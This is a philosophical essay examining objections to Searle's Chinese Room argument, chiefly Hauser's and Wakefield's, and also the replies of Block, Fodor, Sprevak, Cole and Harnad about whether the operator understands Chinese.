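Hauser challenges the operator's claim that he understands no Chinese. Searle, who imagines himself as the operator, concludes that he understands none because this seems quite obvious to him. In 2002 Hauser compared this with Descartes' inference that he could exist without his body because he could clearly imagine doing so. In both cases, what seems true may be false. People who understand Chinese normally know that they do, but it doesn't follow that they always must, and the operator might understand it unconsciously.

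This is less strange than it sounds, because a lot of intelligent work goes on in people without their noticing. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of catching a cricket ball, which he says requires parts of the brain to solve equations that the fielder may never have heard of.

Hauser's 1997 paper explains why he thinks the room can't settle the matter. When someone knows no Chinese, there are ordinarily two kinds of evidence, and they agree: the symbols mean nothing to her, and she can't answer questions in Chinese. Searle designed his example so that they would disagree. The operator's answers are perfect, but he feels completely lost. Anyone who concludes that he doesn't understand is letting the feeling outweigh the answers. Functionalists and behaviourists see no reason to do that. In Hauser's view, the experiment goes against them only if we assume, as he thinks Searle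 does, that thinking is a kind of private experience and that each of us is the authority on our own. But functionalists and behaviourists deny exactly that, so he accuses Searle of begging the question. (Hauser also suspects that if he could somehow run the whole program in his head, he would become aware of what the symbols meant.)

By 1988 Searle had answered objections of this kind by writing that the story doesn't depend on an intuition. He said, as he had in 1984, that it is only a reminder that handling symbols is different from knowing what they mean. Hauser replies that the story then isn't evidence for the principle about syntax and semantics. He argues that Searle uses the principle to defend the story when critics doubt the story, and the story to support the principle when they doubt the principle.

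Searle could also appeal to his Connection Principle, which Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, sums up as the claim that unconscious mental states must in principle be accessible to consciousness. A sleeping woman still believes that Paris is in France, for example, and can bring the belief to mind when she wakes. If the operator could never become aware of his supposed understanding of Chinese, then by this principle it isn't a mental state. Block doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether such hidden states count as "mental", and a computationalist who thinks the operator has Chinese thoughts has no reason to accept the principle. If Searle needs it, his argument no longer starts from a plain fact about himself but from a disputed theory of the unconscious.

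So Hauser gives no evidence that the operator understands Chinese, but he is right that feeling lost doesn't prove the operator doesn't understand it.

Wakefield, however, thinks Searle's argument survives Hauser's objection but fails for a different reason, which is that intuitions about odd cases can't refute a scientific theory of what content is. A defender of Searle doesn't have to rely on introspection, because the operator's behaviour is more mixed than Hauser allows. Suppose someone passes in a note in Chinese saying that the door is unlocked and lunch is getting cold. The operator looks up the symbols, hands back the Chinese for "Thank you, I'm starving", and stays where he is. If someone asks him in English what the note was about, he can't say. Anyone watching him can see this, and it is good evidence that he didn't understand the note.

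Hauser could reply that the operator does understand Chinese, but that his understanding is cut off from his hunger, his legs and his English. That is possible, but the more of the man this understanding is cut off from, the less reason there is to call it his. Cole and, in 1998, Block thought the operator who has memorised the program was more like a case of multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in the same head. If they are right, the English speaker is telling the truth when he says he doesn't understand Chinese, but he can't report what the Chinese speaker understands.

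## Wakefield's reply: a theory of what content is cannot be refuted by intuition

Wakefield (2003), in *The Chinese Room Argument Reconsidered*, holds that Searle's argument survives Hauser's objection about unconscious understanding, and objections from Block and Fodor about who or what runs the program. His own objection, which he calls essentialist, is that computationalism is a theory of what content is, and a judgement about the operator cannot refute a theory of that kind. He makes this objection without arguing that the operator understands Chinese. He also doubts computationalism himself, since he suspects that facts about computation don't settle what a thought is about.

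### What kind of claim computationalism makes

Suppose someone proposes that an aunt is a parent's sister. A friend refutes this by pointing out that her uncle's wife is also her aunt. Nobody needs to examine the uncle's wife, because the proposal was about the word "aunt", and the best evidence of what a word means is what competent speakers would say about particular cases, including unusual ones.

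Computationalism would fail in the same way if it were a proposal about what people mean by "understand" and English speakers agreed that the operator doesn't understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Pinker's complaint that Searle is "merely exploring facts about the English word *understand*". Pinker thinks English speakers hesitate to apply the word to anything too unlike the usual examples, and that their hesitation has no scientific interest.

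Searle and the computationalists disagree about what intentional content is. Wakefield reads computationalism as a scientific theory of the essential nature of that content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that such a theory is supported by what it can explain, and that people may have to revise their intuitions to fit it.

A theory of this kind also does more than redefine a word. In 1978 Schank wrote that by "understand" he meant that his program could link the events of a story into a causal chain. Anyone can use the word that way, and in that sense the program may well understand, but Searle could agree without changing his position. Wakefield's computationalist is talking about the same thing as Searle, and makes a claim about its nature that could be false.

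This is a fair reading of the view Searle attacked, that having a mind is just running the right program. Hauser had likewise separated the theory that thought is computation from what he called "AI proper", the claim that computers can think or do think. Computers could think even if that theory were false, just as there could be water in a bottle even if chemists were wrong about what water is. Part of Hauser's complaint is that Searle claims to argue against thinking computers but actually argues against something else.

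But not every computationalist can use Wakefield's reply. David Lewis, one of the main developers of the computational theory of mind, thought that we learn what mental states are by collecting what everybody takes for granted about them, such as that people in pain usually try to make it stop. On his approach, common opinion helps determine what the theory is about. If everybody takes it for granted that a man who can't say what any Chinese word means doesn't understand Chinese, Lewis has to give that some weight.

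### Water inside a diamond

Wakefield's reply draws on an account of words like "water" that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam worked out in the 1970s. People used the word long before they knew any chemistry. They applied it to the stuff in rivers, wells and rain, and assumed that these samples had some underlying nature in common, though they didn't know what it was. By "water" they meant anything with that nature. Chemists eventually found out that it was H2O. So anything that is H2O is water, however it looks, and a clear, refreshing liquid with some other composition isn't water, even if nobody can taste the difference. (Experiments suggest that ordinary speakers are less strict about this than Putnam was.)

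Wakefield (2018), in *Freud and Philosophy of Mind, Volume 1*, calls an account along these lines "black-box-essentialist". On such an account, people can talk about whatever is in the box before anyone has opened it. His version follows a suggestion Searle made in 1983, so Searle could hardly object to the method itself, although he could object to using it to defend computationalism.

By this method, some very strange things count as water. Under tens of thousands of atmospheres of pressure, water becomes a kind of ice that stays solid well above 100°C, and geologists have found this kind of ice inside diamonds. Suppose a woman who knows water only from rivers, rain and frozen puddles looks at a speck of it through the wall of a heated pressure chamber. The speck is hot, it doesn't flow, and nobody could drink it. She says it is quite obvious that it isn't water, frozen or otherwise.

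She is right that the speck lacks the features by which she recognises water, but chemists never claimed that water has those features under all conditions. They can explain why water flows in a river but not in the chamber. If she insists that the missing features prove them wrong, she must be assuming that those features are what makes something water, and so she has already rejected the theory that water is H2O.

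Where a sample comes from doesn't affect what kind it belongs to, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives the example of vitamin C, which chemists can synthesise. Vitamin C made in a factory is still vitamin C. Defenders of strong AI hope that the same is true of thoughts.

Wakefield's book on Freud contains an example closer to the Chinese Room. When Freud claimed that people have unconscious thoughts, the usual objection was that he was contradicting himself, because "mental" meant "conscious". Wakefield reconstructs Freud's answer by analogy with water. Conscious states are the samples, and a state is mental if it has whatever nature makes those samples mental. Freud thought that what made them mental was that they represented something, and that a brain state could do this without being conscious. He could have been wrong about that, but he wasn't misusing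 a word, and his critics couldn't show that there were no unconscious thoughts just because the idea sounded absurd to them.

Wakefield is just as strict with arguments on Freud's side. People sometimes carry out an order given under hypnosis without knowing why, and Freud's supporters took this as evidence of unconscious mental states. Wakefield thinks such cases beg the question unless there is already an argument about what makes a state mental, because Freud's opponents could accept that people do this and say the cause is an ordinary brain process with nothing mental about it.

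### From the diamond to the room

Applied to the Chinese Room, the reply runs as follows:

1. Computationalism is a scientific theory of what intentional content is. It is not an analysis of the word "understand".
2. Such a theory starts from standard cases of content and looks for what underlies them.
3. Theories like this often give surprising verdicts on non-standard cases.
4. The operator is a non-standard case.
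5. So the intuition that he has no Chinese thoughts counts against computationalism only if we already assume that computationalism is false.

Wakefield's summary of his argument covers what kind of theory computationalism is, its surprising implications, and the conclusion that intuition begs the question. The step about starting from standard cases is a reconstruction based on his book about Freud. The step about the operator is also a reconstruction, though the argument obviously needs it.

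A standard case of having Chinese thoughts might be a woman in Chengdu reading a menu. If computationalism is true, her brain is running a program as she reads, but she is aware of the dumplings on the menu and not of the program. She can also tell her husband what she has read, and it may make her hungry. The operator, by contrast, pays close attention to every step of the program and has no idea that anyone has mentioned dumplings. So he lacks nearly everything by which we recognise that somebody understands a menu, much as the hot ice lacks nearly everything by which we recognise water.

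Just as chemists can explain why the ice doesn't flow, a computationalist can explain why the operator says he understands nothing. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back but don't connect the symbols with his English or his appetite, so he can't tell us in English what the menu offers, and it doesn't make him hungry. If the theory leads us to expect him to deny that he understands Chinese, his denial is poor evidence against it.

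But Searle could dispute that the operator is a non-standard case. People often look at Chinese characters without understanding them. A theory of content has to get ordinary failures of understanding right as well as ordinary successes, and Searle insisted that his ignorance of Chinese would be the same inside the room as outside it. If so, his judgment that he doesn't understand Chinese is more like noticing that a brick isn't water than like misjudging a speck of hot ice.

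I think Wakefield has the stronger argument, though the point isn't trivial. An ordinary person who can't read Chinese also can't answer questions in it and isn't running a program for answering them, so computationalism implies that he doesn't understand Chinese. It also implies that the choir singing in Latin doesn't understand the words. But the operator runs a program good enough to pass for a Chinese speaker, and according to computationalism that is what matters. Someone who says the operator is just like any other English speaker faced with a Chinese newspaper has assumed that running the program makes no difference.

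A more serious doubt is whether content is like water. Kripke himself thought that pain is not. If a woman feels sure that there could be heat without moving molecules, he would say that she is imagining something else that causes the sensation of heat, which is distinct from heat itself. He argued that we can't treat pain this way, because anything that feels like pain *is* pain, and no fact about its hidden nature could show that a person is wrong about whether he is in pain. If understanding is like pain, then a man who seems to himself to have no Chinese thoughts has none, and comparing him to hot ice is a mistake.

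Understanding doesn't seem to be quite like pain, because people can be wrong about whether they understand something. A student feels sure that he follows a proof until he has to explain it. A woman says she has no idea how to get to her cousin's house, then drives there without a wrong turn. Putnam argued that two people could feel the same and yet be thinking about different liquids, if one had grown up with water and the other with a perfect lookalike. If he was right, how a thought seems doesn't settle what it is about. Searle disagreed, and went on treating meaning as subjective and tied to consciousness. Anyone who agrees with Searle has a reason to resist Wakefield's reply, but that reason is a theory of meaning, which the story of the room doesn't establish.

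Wakefield is closer to Searle on this than his reply might suggest. He argues in his 2001 dissertation, *Do Unconscious Mental States Exist?*, that a brain state that isn't conscious has content only if its natural function is to represent what some conscious content represents. He concludes that conscious and unconscious content are essentially different. If he is right, a computationalist who looks for one underlying nature in both won't find it, just as mineralogists found that "jade" covered two different minerals. But Wakefield reaches this conclusion through a long argument about what could fix the content of a brain state, not from an intuition about an odd case.

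Content may also have no hidden nature. Weeds, for example, have no essence for botanists to discover, because a weed is just a plant that somebody doesn't want. Wakefield has given a black-box account of medical disorder too, but Fagerberg (2023), in *Medical Disorder Is Not a Black Box Essentialist Concept*, argues that this account is wrong. So it is controversial which of the concepts Wakefield has analysed this way work like "water", and a computationalist who uses his reply has to assume that content does.

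### Does computationalism have the standing of chemistry?

We side with the chemists against the woman at the pressure chamber largely because chemistry is well established. In the 1780s Henry Cavendish burned hydrogen and got water. In 1800 William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle ran a current through water and got hydrogen and oxygen back. Chemists kept arguing about the formula for decades (John Dalton thought it was HO), and philosophers of chemistry still argue about whether "H2O" is an adequate description, since the molecules in a glass of water keep breaking up and swapping parts. But anyone who doubts that the hot speck is water can cool it, release the pressure, and watch it melt.

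Computationalism has nothing comparable to this. The philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2013) says the computational theory of mind is "in no sense a scientific theory", because it has little testable content and much of the debate about it takes place in philosophy journals. This is too sweeping a verdict on everything that goes by the name, since psychologists do build computational models of how people subtract, read or recognise faces, and test them against people's mistakes and response times. Fodor used to defend the computational approach by arguing that there was considerable evidence for it and that critics like Searle offered no alternative explanation.

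But this is mainly evidence about how mental processes work. A psychologist who models subtraction assumes that the symbols in the model stand for numbers, and asks what people do with them. The model's success doesn't show that standing for a number consists in being part of the right program. Fodor himself distinguished the two claims. In 1980 he conceded that running the same program as a person's brain isn't enough for having that person's beliefs, and suggested that causal links with the world supply the rest. So one of the theory's leading defenders didn't hold the version that Wakefield's reply protects.

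Better chatbots would not settle the dispute between Searle and the computationalists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the large language models that now write essays and explain what a hamburger is. These models show that people were wrong to think no program could talk so well, but Searle was not one of those people, since the operator's answers in his thought experiment were already as good as a native speaker's. He and the computationalists disagree about whether anything that produces such answers by running a program thereby has thoughts about hamburgers.

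Wakefield does not claim that anyone has the theory of content that computationalists need. In 2018 he called the question of how a brain state without consciousness can have content "surely the most interesting question of all", and said that philosophers of mind had yet to resolve it. In discussing Freud, he separates showing that a surprising claim makes sense from showing that it is true. Comparing content to water helps with the first. It lets a computationalist say coherently that the operator has Chinese thoughts he knows nothing about, but it gives no reason to believe that he has them.

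The reply may not need more than that. The evidence about water was much weaker in 1790 than it is now, but a speck of hot ice still wouldn't have shown that Cavendish was on the wrong track. A theory doesn't have to be established before we can see that a particular objection to it fails. But if a theory has little else in its favour, people who find its consequences incredible don't have to believe it, even if Wakefield's reply succeeds.

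### Could anything count against the theory?

An obvious worry is that this reply would protect any theory. Suppose someone claims that thinking consists in containing warm liquid. We object that a teapot contains warm liquid but doesn't think. The theorist replies that this is a scientific theory of the essence of thought, that such theories often give surprising results in non-standard cases, and that a teapot is such a case, so our intuition that it doesn't think begs the question.

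We can refute this theory without the teapot. A woman who believes it is raining and a man who believes it is dry both contain warm liquid, and the theory can't explain why only she takes an umbrella. It also implies that they go on thinking under a general anaesthetic. Wakefield's reply doesn't protect a theory from standard cases like these. Computationalism could fail in the same way. If two people were in the same computational state but one believed it was raining and the other believed it was dry, the computationalist would have to find a relevant difference in their computations or give up the theory.

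So judgements about particular cases still matter. We need them to pick out the samples, since nobody could look for the nature of water without being able to recognise some. They also show what a theory has to explain. A theory of content, for example, presumably has to explain why a thought about hamburgers is about hamburgers and not something else. Wakefield's own argument against computationalism relies on this.

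But standard cases won't always be enough to decide between theories. Suppose someone proposes that content consists in running the right program *in a living brain*. Everyone who has ever indisputably understood Chinese had a living brain, so this theory fits the standard cases as well as computationalism does. The two theories differ only on cases like the Chinese room and the beer-can computer. If we aren't allowed to use our intuitions about those cases, it is hard to see how we could choose.

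Chemists can answer a similar rival to their theory, that water is H2O *found on Earth*, by melting some ice from a comet and showing that it dissolves salt and puts out fires like any other water. "Found on Earth" explains nothing, so they can drop it. A computationalist would like to drop "in a living brain" for the same reason. Pinker, for example, thinks that the brain gets its powers from the way its parts are connected to process information, in which case neurons are just one way of getting the right connections.

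He may be right, but the comparison with the comet fails when it comes to content. We can test whether the beer cans produce the same answers as a brain, and if we only want to explain the answers, the explanation doesn't need the living brain, just as it didn't need the Earth. But Searle wants an explanation of content, and we have no test for content in the beer cans that doesn't already depend on one of the two theories. Banning intuitions about odd cases therefore leaves the theories tied. That stops Searle from claiming a refutation, but it also stops computationalists from claiming that good science favours their theory over the one about living brains.

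### Discounting an intuition or outweighing it

Wakefield's reply develops an idea of Block's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a piece he wrote in 1998. But Block had already suggested in 1980 that we might one day adjust our concept of understanding to include certain robots, much as people once adjusted their concept of a fish to exclude whales.

Wakefield's reply is harder for Searle to dismiss than Block's. Block talks of adjusting the concept of understanding, so Searle can answer that his argument was about the old concept, and that in the old sense the operator still understands nothing. On Wakefield's version, the concept stays the same. People always meant "whatever these samples have in common", and only their knowledge of it changes. Someone who learns that the hot speck is water has learned something about water, and hasn't started using the word in a new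 sense.

Block is more careful than Wakefield in another respect, because he says that evidence can outweigh an intuition, which implies that the intuition has some weight. Wakefield says that intuitions of this kind can't be used to judge the theory at all, because that begs the question. But suppose someone in 1780 shows the hot speck to an apprentice who has no opinion about what water is, and asks him if he thinks it is water. He says no, because things that look and behave so differently are usually different stuff. He is wrong, but his reason is sensible and doesn't depend on rejecting anybody's theory.

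An open-minded reader could treat the Chinese Room in the same way. In her experience, people who can't say what any word of a language means don't understand the language. The operator can't say what any Chinese word means, so he probably doesn't understand Chinese. This is only weak evidence, because her experience doesn't include anyone running a program like the operator's, but it doesn't assume that computationalism is false. It would count for practically nothing against a theory as well supported as chemistry, but computationalism has much less support, so it may reasonably make her a little more doubtful of computationalism.

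Searle wanted much more than that. He presented the operator as a counterexample, which would refute the theory however much it explained. This requires us to be sure that the operator has no Chinese thoughts, and readers can't be sure of that if they take seriously the possibility that having such thoughts consists in running the program. So Wakefield's charge holds against Searle's use of the intuition, but not against every possible use of it.

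Wakefield also calls Searle's argument unsound. Philosophers usually call a valid argument unsound only if it has a false premise. But the essentialist reply shows at most that Searle hasn't given opponents a good reason to accept one premise, that he could run the program without coming to understand Chinese. That premise could still be true, just as the man at the bank could be honest even though his only reference came from a woman he had vouched for himself.

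If Wakefield is right to doubt computationalism, the premise is probably true. Running the program wouldn't be enough to give the operator thoughts about hamburgers if facts about computation can't settle what a thought is about, so Searle would be right about him. Searle's argument would then be sound in the strict sense, but useless for persuading anyone who hadn't already heard a better argument. Perhaps Wakefield calls it "unsound" only in the everyday sense, meaning that we shouldn't rely on it.

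If the operator didn't run the program, computationalism would imply nothing about what he understands, and there would be no surprising verdict to explain away. Fodor came to think that he doesn't run it. Wakefield agrees with Searle that the operator does run it, and so needs the essentialist reply to keep him from being a counterexample.

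## Whether the operator runs the program, and whether that answers Wakefield

Searle's defenders can answer Wakefield by pointing out that the claim about the operator comes from strong AI, which holds that whatever runs the right program thereby understands Chinese. If the operator runs that program, strong AI implies that he understands Chinese, and Searle only has to check whether he does.

Suppose a shopkeeper promises that anyone who drinks his tonic will sleep through the night. A customer drinks it and lies awake until morning. The shopkeeper can't accuse her of assuming that the tonic doesn't work, because she tested his promise and told him the result.

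Searle described his argument this way from the start. In the abstract of his 1980 article, he says he aims to show that a human agent "could instantiate the program and still not have the relevant intentionality". On this reading, he takes the link between program and understanding from his opponents and adds only that the operator runs the program and doesn't understand Chinese.

Wakefield objects to the way Searle supports the second of these additions, but other critics have disputed the first.

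### Becoming the machine

People can usually inspect only their own minds directly. A woman who wonders what her cat is thinking can't become the cat to find out. Stevan Harnad noticed that strong AI implies one exception. If mental states depend on the program and not on the hardware, she can become the hardware by running the program herself, and see whether she has the mental states. Harnad calls this "Searle's periscope".

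Defenders of strong AI can't easily object that a person is the wrong kind of hardware. In *Harnad responds*, a reply to Searle, Harnad accepts that a machine's hardware is causally connected to the software it runs, but says that the physical details "are not relevant to the computation".

Restrepo (2012), in *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room*, defends a similar reading of the argument, though he doesn't discuss Wakefield. He compares the operator to a participant in a psychology experiment, such as one in which psychologists scrambled the order of a story to see how well people could still follow it. The psychologists drew conclusions about the people, and nobody objected that the results were about a system made up of a person and a screen. Restrepo argues that if critics could make this objection to the Chinese Room, they could make it to any psychology experiment whose results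 they disliked.

But Restrepo doesn't think the experiment supports Searle. He says nobody has proved that the operator doesn't understand Chinese, and he announces a sequel arguing that the operator does. So someone can agree with Searle that the operator runs the program, and that the operator's understanding is what counts, without giving up computationalism. This helps Searle's defenders, because it means these two claims don't beg the question. But the case against strong AI then depends entirely on the claim that the operator doesn't understand Chinese, which Wakefield disputes.

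### Running a program and having its thoughts

Some of Restrepo's evidence that the operator runs the program is historical. When Turing wrote his paper on computable numbers in the 1930s, a computer was a person who calculated by following a method that somebody else supplied. Businesses, governments and research establishments employed many thousands of them. In 1950 Turing explained digital computers by comparing them to a human computer who follows fixed rules from a book and has an unlimited supply of paper, which very nearly describes Searle's operator. Restrepo imagines an employer refusing to pay one of these clerks on the grounds that a composite of clerk, papers, pencils and erasers did the sums, not the clerk.

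The operator seems to run the program in the same sense that the clerks ran theirs. But a clerk could work out the path of a shell without knowing anything about artillery. Similarly, a person who runs a program may not have whatever understanding it produces.

Searle and his opponents have both been vague about whether the computer or the program is supposed to be the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Schank announced in a title that his group's computer understood stories, but in the text attributed the understanding to the program. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Searle's 1980 statement that, according to strong AI, the right sort of programmed computer "really is a mind". In Scientific American in 1990, Searle wrote that it was the program that "would literally be a mind". If the program is the mind, then the operator is only what the mind runs on,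 and strong AI doesn't imply that he will understand anything.

### Block's nine-to-five job

In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Ned Block (1995) uses this difference to argue that the operator implements a system that understands Chinese without being one.

In Block's version of the room, a number on a blackboard shows the operator's current state. If it is 17, he takes book 17 from the library and looks up the characters that have just come in. The instructions he finds also depend on what is already on his scratch pad. They specify what to change there, what to write on the slip he pushes out under the door, and which number to put on the blackboard next. He does the job of a central processor, which is only one of many chips in a computer. Block says we can't infer that the system doesn't understand Chinese from the fact that the operator doesn't, just as we can't infer that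 Bill's company has never sold uranium to North Korea from the fact that Bill hasn't.

Restrepo replies that the operator's company would have only one member, and that if a company like that is guilty, so is its member. He may be right about guilt, but the principle doesn't hold in general, since a limited company with a single owner can be insolvent while the owner is rich.

When Searle has the operator memorise everything, Block answers that the other components are still there but harder to see. An operator who used to copy symbols from one piece of paper to another must now copy them between the mental equivalents of those papers. A laptop shows how this could work when it runs a program that imitates a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982 with 64 kilobytes of memory. A game can run out of memory on the imitated machine while the laptop, which does all the computing, has plenty to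 spare.

Block also imagines the work as a nine-to-five job. Until five o'clock the man responds to everybody as the program dictates, except when he glances at his watch. If someone speaks to him in English, he might even answer with a badly pronounced "No speak English", a phrase the simulated Chinese speaker once memorised, without recognising it as English. At five he stops work and reacts to Chinese like anyone else who speaks only English.

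The Chinese speaker's dependence on the man is one-sided. If the man gives up his job to become a magician, the Chinese speaker disappears. If the Chinese speaker decides to become a magician, the plan must wait until the man is next at work. Searle would agree about the dependence. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply*, which arranges passages from Block and Searle as a dialogue, includes Searle's remark that the Chinese subsystem is "simply a part of the English subsystem". He and Block disagree about whether this part has any thoughts.

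Restrepo objects that bilingual people with jobs don't usually have multiple personalities. He adds that if the operator did contain a second person, that person would be running the program, and the operator's ignorance would no longer be relevant. But Block has explained that the operator runs the program, because he reads the English instructions and can stop whenever he likes. Restrepo assumes that whoever has the Chinese thoughts must be carrying out the steps, which Block denies.

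Wakefield holds that Searle's argument survives a version of this reply that Block published in 1998. One reason to agree with him is that computationalists claim having a thought consists in being in a certain computational state. If a man who has memorised the program goes through the right states, they must explain why the thoughts aren't his. Saying that he goes through the states on someone else's behalf explains this only if there is someone else.

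Block doesn't claim to have proved that there is somebody other than the man. He says we will think of the man as implementing a Chinese speaker to the extent that we find the symbol-processing theory of mind plausible as an empirical theory. He adds that the theory isn't a proposal about our everyday concept, which brings him close to the essentialist reply. But Searle needs to show that there is nobody else, and the man's ignorance doesn't show that.

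In 2002 Jack Copeland identified the premise Searle would need, which Causey quotes in *A Critique of Pure Computation*: if the man doesn't understand the story, then no part of him does. Copeland sees no reason to believe this. Causey's paper, an undergraduate essay, tries to supply one by repeating the thought experiment on every smaller understander that might be inside the man, then on any inside those, and so on. But Searle's experiment depends on the operator saying that he doesn't understand, and an understander inside him would say that it did.

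### Fodor and the man in the middle

Jerry Fodor denies that the operator runs the program. In "Yin and Yang in the Chinese Room" (1991), he proposed that a system instantiates a program only if each symbol is the proximate cause of its effect, with nothing in between. In a computer, the charge in one circuit switches the next. In the room, a character on a slip of paper has its effect only after a man looks something up, decides to do as the book says, and writes something down. Fodor concluded that Searle's setup is not the machine that a Chinese speaker's brain instantiates, and so has no bearing on whether such a machine would understand Chinese.

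Wakefield calls this the "deviant causal chain" reply, after a familiar problem in philosophy. Donald Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands shake and he lets go. His wish caused the man's fall, but the climber didn't drop him on purpose, because the wish caused the fall in the wrong way. Fodor thinks the symbols in the room also cause their effects in the wrong way.

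Searle called Fodor's objection perhaps the "most desperate" criticism of his argument. He said that, according to Fodor, the man fails to carry out the program's steps precisely because he sets out to carry them out, and that Fodor "offers no argument for this extraordinary claim".

Fodor's rule excludes too much, even if he could argue from cases like the climber's that routes might matter here. Many programs run on a laptop only because a second program, an interpreter, reads each instruction and carries it out. The interpreter comes between the symbol and its effect much as the operator does, yet nobody denies that the laptop is running the program. Fodor's rule would also mean that the human computers weren't running their programs.

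Fodor could narrow the rule so that it excludes only go-betweens with minds of their own. Hilary Putnam set a precedent in 1967 when, to exclude swarms of bees, he ruled out as a candidate for feeling pain any organism made of parts that could themselves feel pain. But suppose we replace the operator with a mindless device that looks up the same characters in the same books and writes the same answers. On the narrower rule, the room now runs the program and may understand Chinese, although its answers are the same as before. Understanding would then depend on what a component is like apart from what it does, which is awkward for a computationalist to accept.

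Wakefield says that Searle's argument survives Fodor's reply as well, and here he seems to be on firm ground.

### Programs the room can't run

Sprevak (2007), in *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*, makes a more limited objection. He argues that Searle wrongly relies on the Church-Turing thesis to show that the room can run any program. According to this thesis, whatever a person could calculate by following a fixed procedure, a Turing machine could calculate too. (A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.)

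The thesis is about which answers can be calculated, and two machines can reach the same answers by different programs. One clerk might sort a stack of invoices by repeatedly swapping neighbours, while another might split the stack in half, sort each half, and merge them. Their sorted stacks would be identical, but they would have run different programs. Similarly, the operator might be able to produce all the answers that a program would give without running that program.

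Searle would say the rule book can describe any program one step at a time. But if the program is written for a thousand processors working at once, a man who does each processor's work in turn is arguably running a different program that imitates the first. Sprevak concludes that someone could accept Searle's argument and still hold that understanding consists in running a program. Filipovic (2017), in *Chinese room and program identity*, calls this an atypical criticism because Sprevak agrees with Searle that there is no understanding of Chinese in the room.

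The objection weakens Searle's claim that his opponents can choose any program they like. But it doesn't help those who hoped to get understanding from an ordinary computer that works one step at a time, because the operator can work that way too. They would have to say that the right program needs a particular kind of machine, and strong AI would then no longer apply unconditionally to everything from neurons to beer cans.

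*We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope of the Church Turing Thesis* goes further and claims to resolve the Chinese Room argument with formalisms more powerful than any Turing machine. If a mind needed such a formalism, the operator couldn't carry it out with a pencil and a rule book, and a digital computer couldn't run it either. Searle could therefore accept that minds need one without giving up his case against strong AI.

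### A mind that belongs to neither the man nor the room

The virtual mind reply accepts that the operator runs the program and doesn't understand Chinese. On this view, running the program may create a new mind, which is neither the operator nor the whole system. Marvin Minsky suggested this in 1980, as did Sloman and Croucher. McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, borrowed names from Robert Louis Stevenson's story, calling the operator Mr Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy thought that Jekyll could, if he met certain other conditions for understanding. In Stevenson's story the two seem to take turns with one body, whereas here Hyde interprets the program that specifies Jekyll.

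David Cole argued for the reply in the 1990s by imagining that the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?", "Where do you live?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't give Searle's height or address, and his memories and opinions won't affect them. So Cole says that if anyone understands the questions, it is someone with the beliefs and desires that the program supplies, not Searle.

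Cole also imagines a single program that answers questions in Chinese and in Korean. The Chinese answers seem to come from someone who knows no Korean, and the Korean answers from someone with different memories who knows no Chinese. One mind can't both know Korean and not know it, so there would have to be two minds, and neither the one operator nor the one system can be identical with both. The argument works only if there are minds behind the answers. A novelist can write letters from two characters who don't speak each other's language, and nobody concludes that she has created two people who understand what they write.

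Tim Maudlin wrote in 1989 that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", and thought Searle had never properly answered the point. In 1996 David Chalmers called the operator a "demon" who merely helps the causes along. He argued that the Chinese experiences and the demon's experiences arise from quite distinct organisations.

Chalmers also imagines starting with millions of demons that together do the work of a brain, and having them take over each other's work until one demon does everything. Restrepo compares this to arguing that a man with no hair isn't bald, because removing a single hair never makes anyone bald. He is right that a series of small steps can't prove that the last demon fails to understand. But Chalmers's point about the two organisations doesn't depend on these steps.

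If the virtual mind reply is right, strong AI doesn't imply that the operator would understand Chinese, so his failure to understand it isn't evidence against strong AI. Searle's periscope doesn't help his argument either, because if Searle becomes the hardware, he learns only what it is like to be the hardware.

Searle's defenders may see the distinction between the operator and the virtual mind as an excuse. That isn't quite fair, since several of Searle's critics drew it in their first responses to his article, and programmers use it every day. But the reply does make understanding harder to check. The operator could report on his own understanding, and nobody has suggested a comparable way to check the virtual mind's.

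Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist who also rejects strong AI, finds the reply incredible. He imagines enlarging the room to the size of India, with Indians doing the processing. He thinks it very implausible that "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" accompanies a person's carrying out an algorithm without affecting that person's consciousness. But this is an intuition about a very odd case, and Wakefield's objection to Searle's intuition applies to it too. Penrose gives no reason to expect that a second mind would affect the first.

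Harnad argued against virtual minds in a published exchange in 1992. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as scornful of such "heroic resorts to metaphysics". His complaint has some force, because a computationalist who introduces an extra mind to explain why the operator notices nothing has no independent evidence that it exists. This is a reason to doubt that there is a virtual mind, but it doesn't show that there isn't one.

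### What would count as a failed prediction

Even if Wakefield is right about Block and Fodor, and strong AI does imply that the operator himself understands Chinese, the shopkeeper can still ask his customer how she knows that she didn't sleep.

She could be wrong. Some people with insomnia spend a night in a sleep laboratory and report in the morning that they hardly slept, although recordings of their brain activity show several hours of sleep. There are two ways to tell whether a prediction came true in this case: her memory of the night and the recording. Doctors trust the recordings partly because they fit what most sleepers say and what anyone watching them sleep can see.

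Searle's prediction has the same problem, though it involves no laboratory experiment. The operator's answers suggest that he understands Chinese, but his own report suggests that he doesn't. Strong AI implies that he has Chinese thoughts, but not that he will notice them. To treat his report as decisive, Searle's defenders must also assume that anyone who had such thoughts would be aware of them. An essentialist will ask why a theory of what content is should have to accept that assumption.

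Harnad answers that there is only one kind of meaning, the kind his thoughts have when he thinks that the cat is on the mat and has something in mind. There is something it is like to think this, and he believes that thoughts get their meaning entirely from that. In his view, everything else, such as the words in a book, has meaning only because someone with a mind can interpret it. Harnad says that Searle's testimony about not understanding Chinese relies "completely" on this view, although Searle had made only "tentative gestures" towards it. He also accepts that the view is a problem for the idea of unconscious thoughts.

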